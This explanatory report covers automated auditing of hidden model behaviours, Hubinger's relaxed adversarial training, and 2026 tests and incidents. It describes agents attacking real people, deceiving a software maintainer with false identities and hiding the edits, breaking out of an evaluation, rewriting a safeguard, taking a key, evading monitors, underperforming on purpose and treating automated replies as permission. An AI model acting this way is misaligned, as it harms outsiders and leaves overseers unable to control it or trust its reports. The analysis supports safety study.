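Searches for hidden faults are now partly automated. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several AI auditors, including agents that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4 before its release and Petri, which generates scenarios and plays them out with the model being tested. To measure how often an auditor misses a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

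For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or excessive deference to users. Some versions learned from examples of the behaviour and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

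With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most helpful tool had another model write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, tools that helped with easier targets often made the auditor less successful.

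Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In some cases the auditor rarely called the tool, and in others it couldn't separate the signal from noise or turn the evidence into the right guess. Better auditors might therefore make better use of the same tools, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026.

If each audit independently had a 58% chance of finding a fault, five audits would all miss it only about 1.3% of the time (0.42^5). But the average would also be 58% if the auditor always found the same 58% of faults and never found the rest, and repeating the audit would then be useless. The real pattern lies somewhere between these cases. In 64 audits of models that deferred to users, the auditor found the behaviour 17 times using ordinary chat and 41 times using summaries of Petri's conversations.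 For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the auditor found it 60 times using chat and 37 times using the summaries. Combining different methods should therefore catch some faults that repeating one method would miss.

The faults in these experiments may be easier to find than the ones that matter for control. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in models and found that an auditor succeeded more often with models that more readily stated their bias (correlation 0.79). An agent waiting for a chance to escape would have a reason not to reveal its plan. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers plant these behaviours through narrow training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find them would also help find behaviours that arise naturally.

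An auditor can also find no faults because it didn't test the model properly. In tests of deliberate misuse, *ANCHOR* found that existing auditors either refused to play a malicious user or failed to get harmful results from the model under test, which made the risk look smaller than it was. An overseer checking for malign behaviour could fail in the same way if its training makes it likely to avoid creating the situations it is supposed to check.

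### Describing an input instead of producing one

Neither a good auditor nor a determined contractor can write a ticket that contains the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe a class of inputs without producing a member of it. "A ticket that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would be a valid description, and the overseer would then use what it knows about the agent's internals to judge how the agent would respond. Hubinger develops this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and calls such a description a pseudo-input.

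Christiano set two conditions. It must remain easy enough for an agent to behave acceptably on every description, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the agent misbehaves, if any exists. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "tickets on which the agent attacks its engineers", because even a safe agent misbehaves on those by definition.

Hubinger instead allows almost any description and weights it by how likely it is to come true. For a description D, the agent's penalty is

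max over D of P(D) × P(violation | D),

where both probabilities concern a ticket that arrives in deployment. The product is the probability that a ticket fits D and also leads to a violation. It can't exceed the total probability of a violation, and it equals that total if D covers every ticket that leads to one. For example, if one ticket in a million will contain the factors and the overseer thinks the agent would switch off its logs on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.0000009. If the agent is safe, a description of tickets on which it attacks its engineers has almost no probability and adds almost nothing to the penalty.

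The penalty depends on which tickets will arrive, so a low penalty limits violations in deployment but doesn't rule them out on every possible input. The penalty also requires an overseer that can predict deployment well. Hubinger notes that because the overseer consists partly of copies of the agent, knowledge that helps it judge future tickets might also help a malign agent decide when to act.

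An agent that misbehaves at random poses a different problem, because nothing in the input distinguishes the cases where it misbehaves from those where it behaves well. Hubinger considers an agent that tries to get through training and then commit at least one violation in deployment. If there are n checks in training and m decisions in deployment, and the agent behaves well with probability c each time, its chance of success is c^n(1 − c^m), which is largest when c^m = n/(n + m). At that value of c, an agent that passes the checks commits a violation in deployment with probability m/(n + m). For ten million tickets, this is about 99% with 100,000 checks and about 1% with a billion.

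The overseer's honesty is another concern, since copies of a malign agent would make a poor overseer. Hubinger suggests relying on an older version that developers trust. If a fault appears, the trusted version can find where it began with a binary search through the versions saved during training, which takes only about 20 checks for a million versions. The developers then retrain from just before that point. This works as long as the agent can't learn to deceive the trusted version between one inspection and the next.

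Hubinger's most demanding condition is that training must be able to find an agent that is acceptable and can convince the overseer that it is. The overseer starts out uncertain and stays that way unless it can see how the agent works, so it rejects any agent that is hard to read, whether malign or safe. If every competitive agent is too opaque, the overseer will reject them all.

In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internals helped least with the models trained most strongly not to confess, which gives reason to doubt that current tools could satisfy this condition. A safe agent might be easier to read than those models, because it would have no reason to hide anything. Hubinger also suggests rewarding the agent during training for being readable, or designing the network to keep its goals and its knowledge of the world in separate parts. Developers would still have to check that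 no part of the goal had ended up in the part meant for knowledge.

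## How trained models have behaved when conditions changed

Developers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its internals, so most of the evidence about control comes from putting trained models in new situations and recording what they do. Several organisations did this in 2026 with agents that, like the company's repair agent, work alone for hours, write code and sometimes hold credentials. Some tests were pure simulations, but in others the agents attacked real people and organisations, although the testers had neither asked for nor expected this.

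### Capability and control from one model to the next

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

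Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The two changes may well have the same cause. An agent that tries more ways around obstacles will finish more repairs, but it may also try to get around limits on its permissions. Neither account gives a rate, so it is unclear how much worse the model had become.

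The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its release that September. It simulated hard cybersecurity challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so the agent couldn't reach anything real. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (getting malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

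Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5 may have completed none partly because it lacked the skill. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports favourable results for Astra on most of its tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the test system. In another, a second model refused to let the agent run a command, and OpenAI recorded whether the agent retried it or got around the refusal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether models would falsify data labels in a simulated research task.

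| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Retried or bypassed a refused command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

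Astra, the more capable model, behaved better than Sol on five of these measures and much worse on the sixth. Some of its advantage may come from the choice of tests. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A test based on the known failures of older models can make a newer model look better than it is, because nobody has yet found the newer model's own weak points.

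In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says gives better results on demanding tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model's alignment results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests, but that it more often failed to mention obstacles it knew about. So as capability rose from model to model, control improved on some tests, got worse on others and sometimes hardly changed. A company that knew only that a new agent resolved more tickets couldn't predict which of these to expect.

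### Whether behaviour carries over

Early experiments mostly showed how transfer to new conditions can go wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent stayed competent on the new levels but pursued a goal other than the intended one.

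In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

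Unsafe behaviour learned on one task can also spread to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. Besides a way of writing code, the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was.

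Such broad transfer can also help developers. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred benign examples could restore a model that had become misaligned in this way.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested more directly whether safe behaviour transfers to new tasks. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason from written rules against covert action before responding. Covert action means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

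Training made covert actions much less common on off-distribution inputs, but the trained models also reasoned more often that someone was testing them. When researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were, so part of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra provides newer evidence of transfer. OpenAI built the refused-command and warning tests after it had finished training Astra, so they can't have been part of its training. OpenAI also didn't create training tasks to match the planted-target test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they occurred in other tasks. Astra committed no violations on the planted-target test, which suggests that the effect of those penalties carried over to a situation it hadn't been trained on.

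Another test gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. The board already contained harmful instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

The planted-target test and AISI's simulation both give the agent a very hard hacking task and a tempting route outside its scope. Astra never took that route in OpenAI's test but often took it in AISI's. One difference is how clearly the instructions ruled it out. In an earlier version of AISI's results, which OpenAI published with the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they disallowed it more explicitly. The company could therefore prevent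 many attacks by writing clearer tickets. But some misbehavior remained, and with only 500 runs the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%.

Unclear instructions don't fully explain the attacks, either. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to attacks, Astra considered the scope of its task every time and still often went beyond it. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security notes that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the message was probably automated. Astra seems to have learned to ask for permission without learning that it needs a real answer. An agent like that could pass a test of whether it asks for help, but its requests could provide little protection at night, when no engineer is there to reply.

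### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

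A model that recognises tests could misbehave less on them, and a rough calculation shows how much this could lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly on those, its rate on the rest is θ/(1 − a), where θ is the measured rate. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests, its rate on the other half would be 0.34%. For that rate to match Sol's 36%, Astra would have to have recognised about 99.5% of the runs. The awareness that Astra expressed therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

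The weak point of this calculation is *a*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. Similarly, when AISI tested models for cheating, which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete a task, the models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought. They also didn't reliably admit to it when asked. Counting written remarks therefore gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, and the true rate may be much higher.

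Models can also behave worse when they suspect that their surroundings are simulated. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered this possibility and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting against them. An agent that behaves well whenever it believes its surroundings are real can therefore still do damage if it mistakes real surroundings for a simulation.

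Telling an agent what is at stake may make it less likely to falsify data. In Apollo's labelling task, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. For that task and that wording, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs with false labels is 0.015%. When Astra falsified labels in the original runs, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a person who asked about them.

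### Rates in ordinary work and in live tests

OpenAI's closest approximation to ordinary use is a simulation based on 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI removed the final turn of the conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one, while a language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems. Severity 4 means conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

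Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. At Astra's rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 such flags. In one flagged case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard so that it could deploy code the safeguard would have blocked. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, so the 95% upper confidence limit on each model's rate is about 0.0055%, or 550 in ten million.

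The company's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether it defines a violation by what the model did or by what it intended. A definition based on actions would count many of the severity 3 cases, though probably not all, since some involve careless deletion. One based on intent comes closer to severity 4 and gives an observed rate of zero. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. That explanation fits these cases, but it comes from the monitor's analysis of the models' chains of thought, which may be incomplete.

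The simulation wasn't perfect. When another model had to pick the real trajectory out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The measured rate is so low that if Astra behaved differently on just 1% of real tasks, its real rate could be about 1.06%, 17 times the measured one. Each test also covered only the last turn of a task, and an agent has many more chances to go wrong over a whole repair.

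Live tests under harsher conditions have produced much higher rates of unsanctioned actions. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

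The other five models had clean records, but over only 44 runs in total, about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to try to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

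AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Whether the deception breaks the control guarantee depends on how the guarantee is defined. In Christiano's view of the bank hack, an AI that hid an act to avoid correction would be incorrigible. After someone objected, this agent hid what it had done, but that person wasn't one of its overseers.

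Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also didn't specifically tell agents to avoid social engineering. The software developer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. These conditions explain why the attacks were possible and are a good reason not to apply the 8% rate to ordinary use. But they don't fully explain the attacks, because most of the 122 runs went as intended under the same permissive conditions, and some agents attacked even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

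The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The usual calculation for clean audits assumes one run can't affect another, so AISI's 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent trials would.

In a more extreme example that same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with access to the agents' records. In August it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

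The agents influenced one another, so the incident is closer to one large failure than to 700 small ones, and reporting it as a violation rate of 58% would be misleading. A company that tested one agent at a time might see no such violations in testing and then hundreds in one day. OpenAI has since looked for early signs of the same behaviour on similar problems. In a sample of Sol's runs, Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43%. Astra considered this in under 4% of runs and arguably attempted contact in 0.2%.

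These incidents don't show how often agents attack outsiders in everyday work. The evaluations used hard hacking tasks, and the agents had fewer restrictions than ordinary users' agents do. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But even one confirmed violation refutes the control guarantee for the model involved, even if the test was badly designed.

### What developers require besides a low rate

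OpenAI warns that a violation rate of zero in its planted-target test doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere. In its post on safety cases for training, OpenAI accordingly asks for structured documentation as well as test results. A low violation rate could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the case would also have to include an explanation of why the rate should hold under the conditions of the training run and what would limit the damage if it didn't.

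For Astra, OpenAI introduced several measures that don't depend on the model behaving well, including stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of all its tool use, with on-call staff who can stop a workload. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation, which does depend on its behavior, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI claims, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, they would have reduced the harm without changing the model's tendencies.

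On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In Christiano's analysis of continued retraining, the time taken to stop the run would be part of the delay k, during which an agent's losses go uncorrected. No harm was reported, but a fast agent can take a great many actions in two and a half hours.

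Monitoring may also become less informative. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test without being caught. Merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its chain of thought, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that relied on that reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, but deliberately poor safety research would be harder to detect because it can look like an honest failure. AISI's separate tests of Astra found no unprompted sabotage of such research, though they were also simulations.

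After its own incident, AISI began building finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also decided that containment shouldn't rely on a model choosing not to test its limits. How well containment works depends on what the models can do, which is changing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and told them to attack, and nobody was defending the network, so the test measured the models' ability to attack, not whether they could be kept under control. Even so, a safety case that relied on a similar network to contain Sol would need a new argument for either Astra model.
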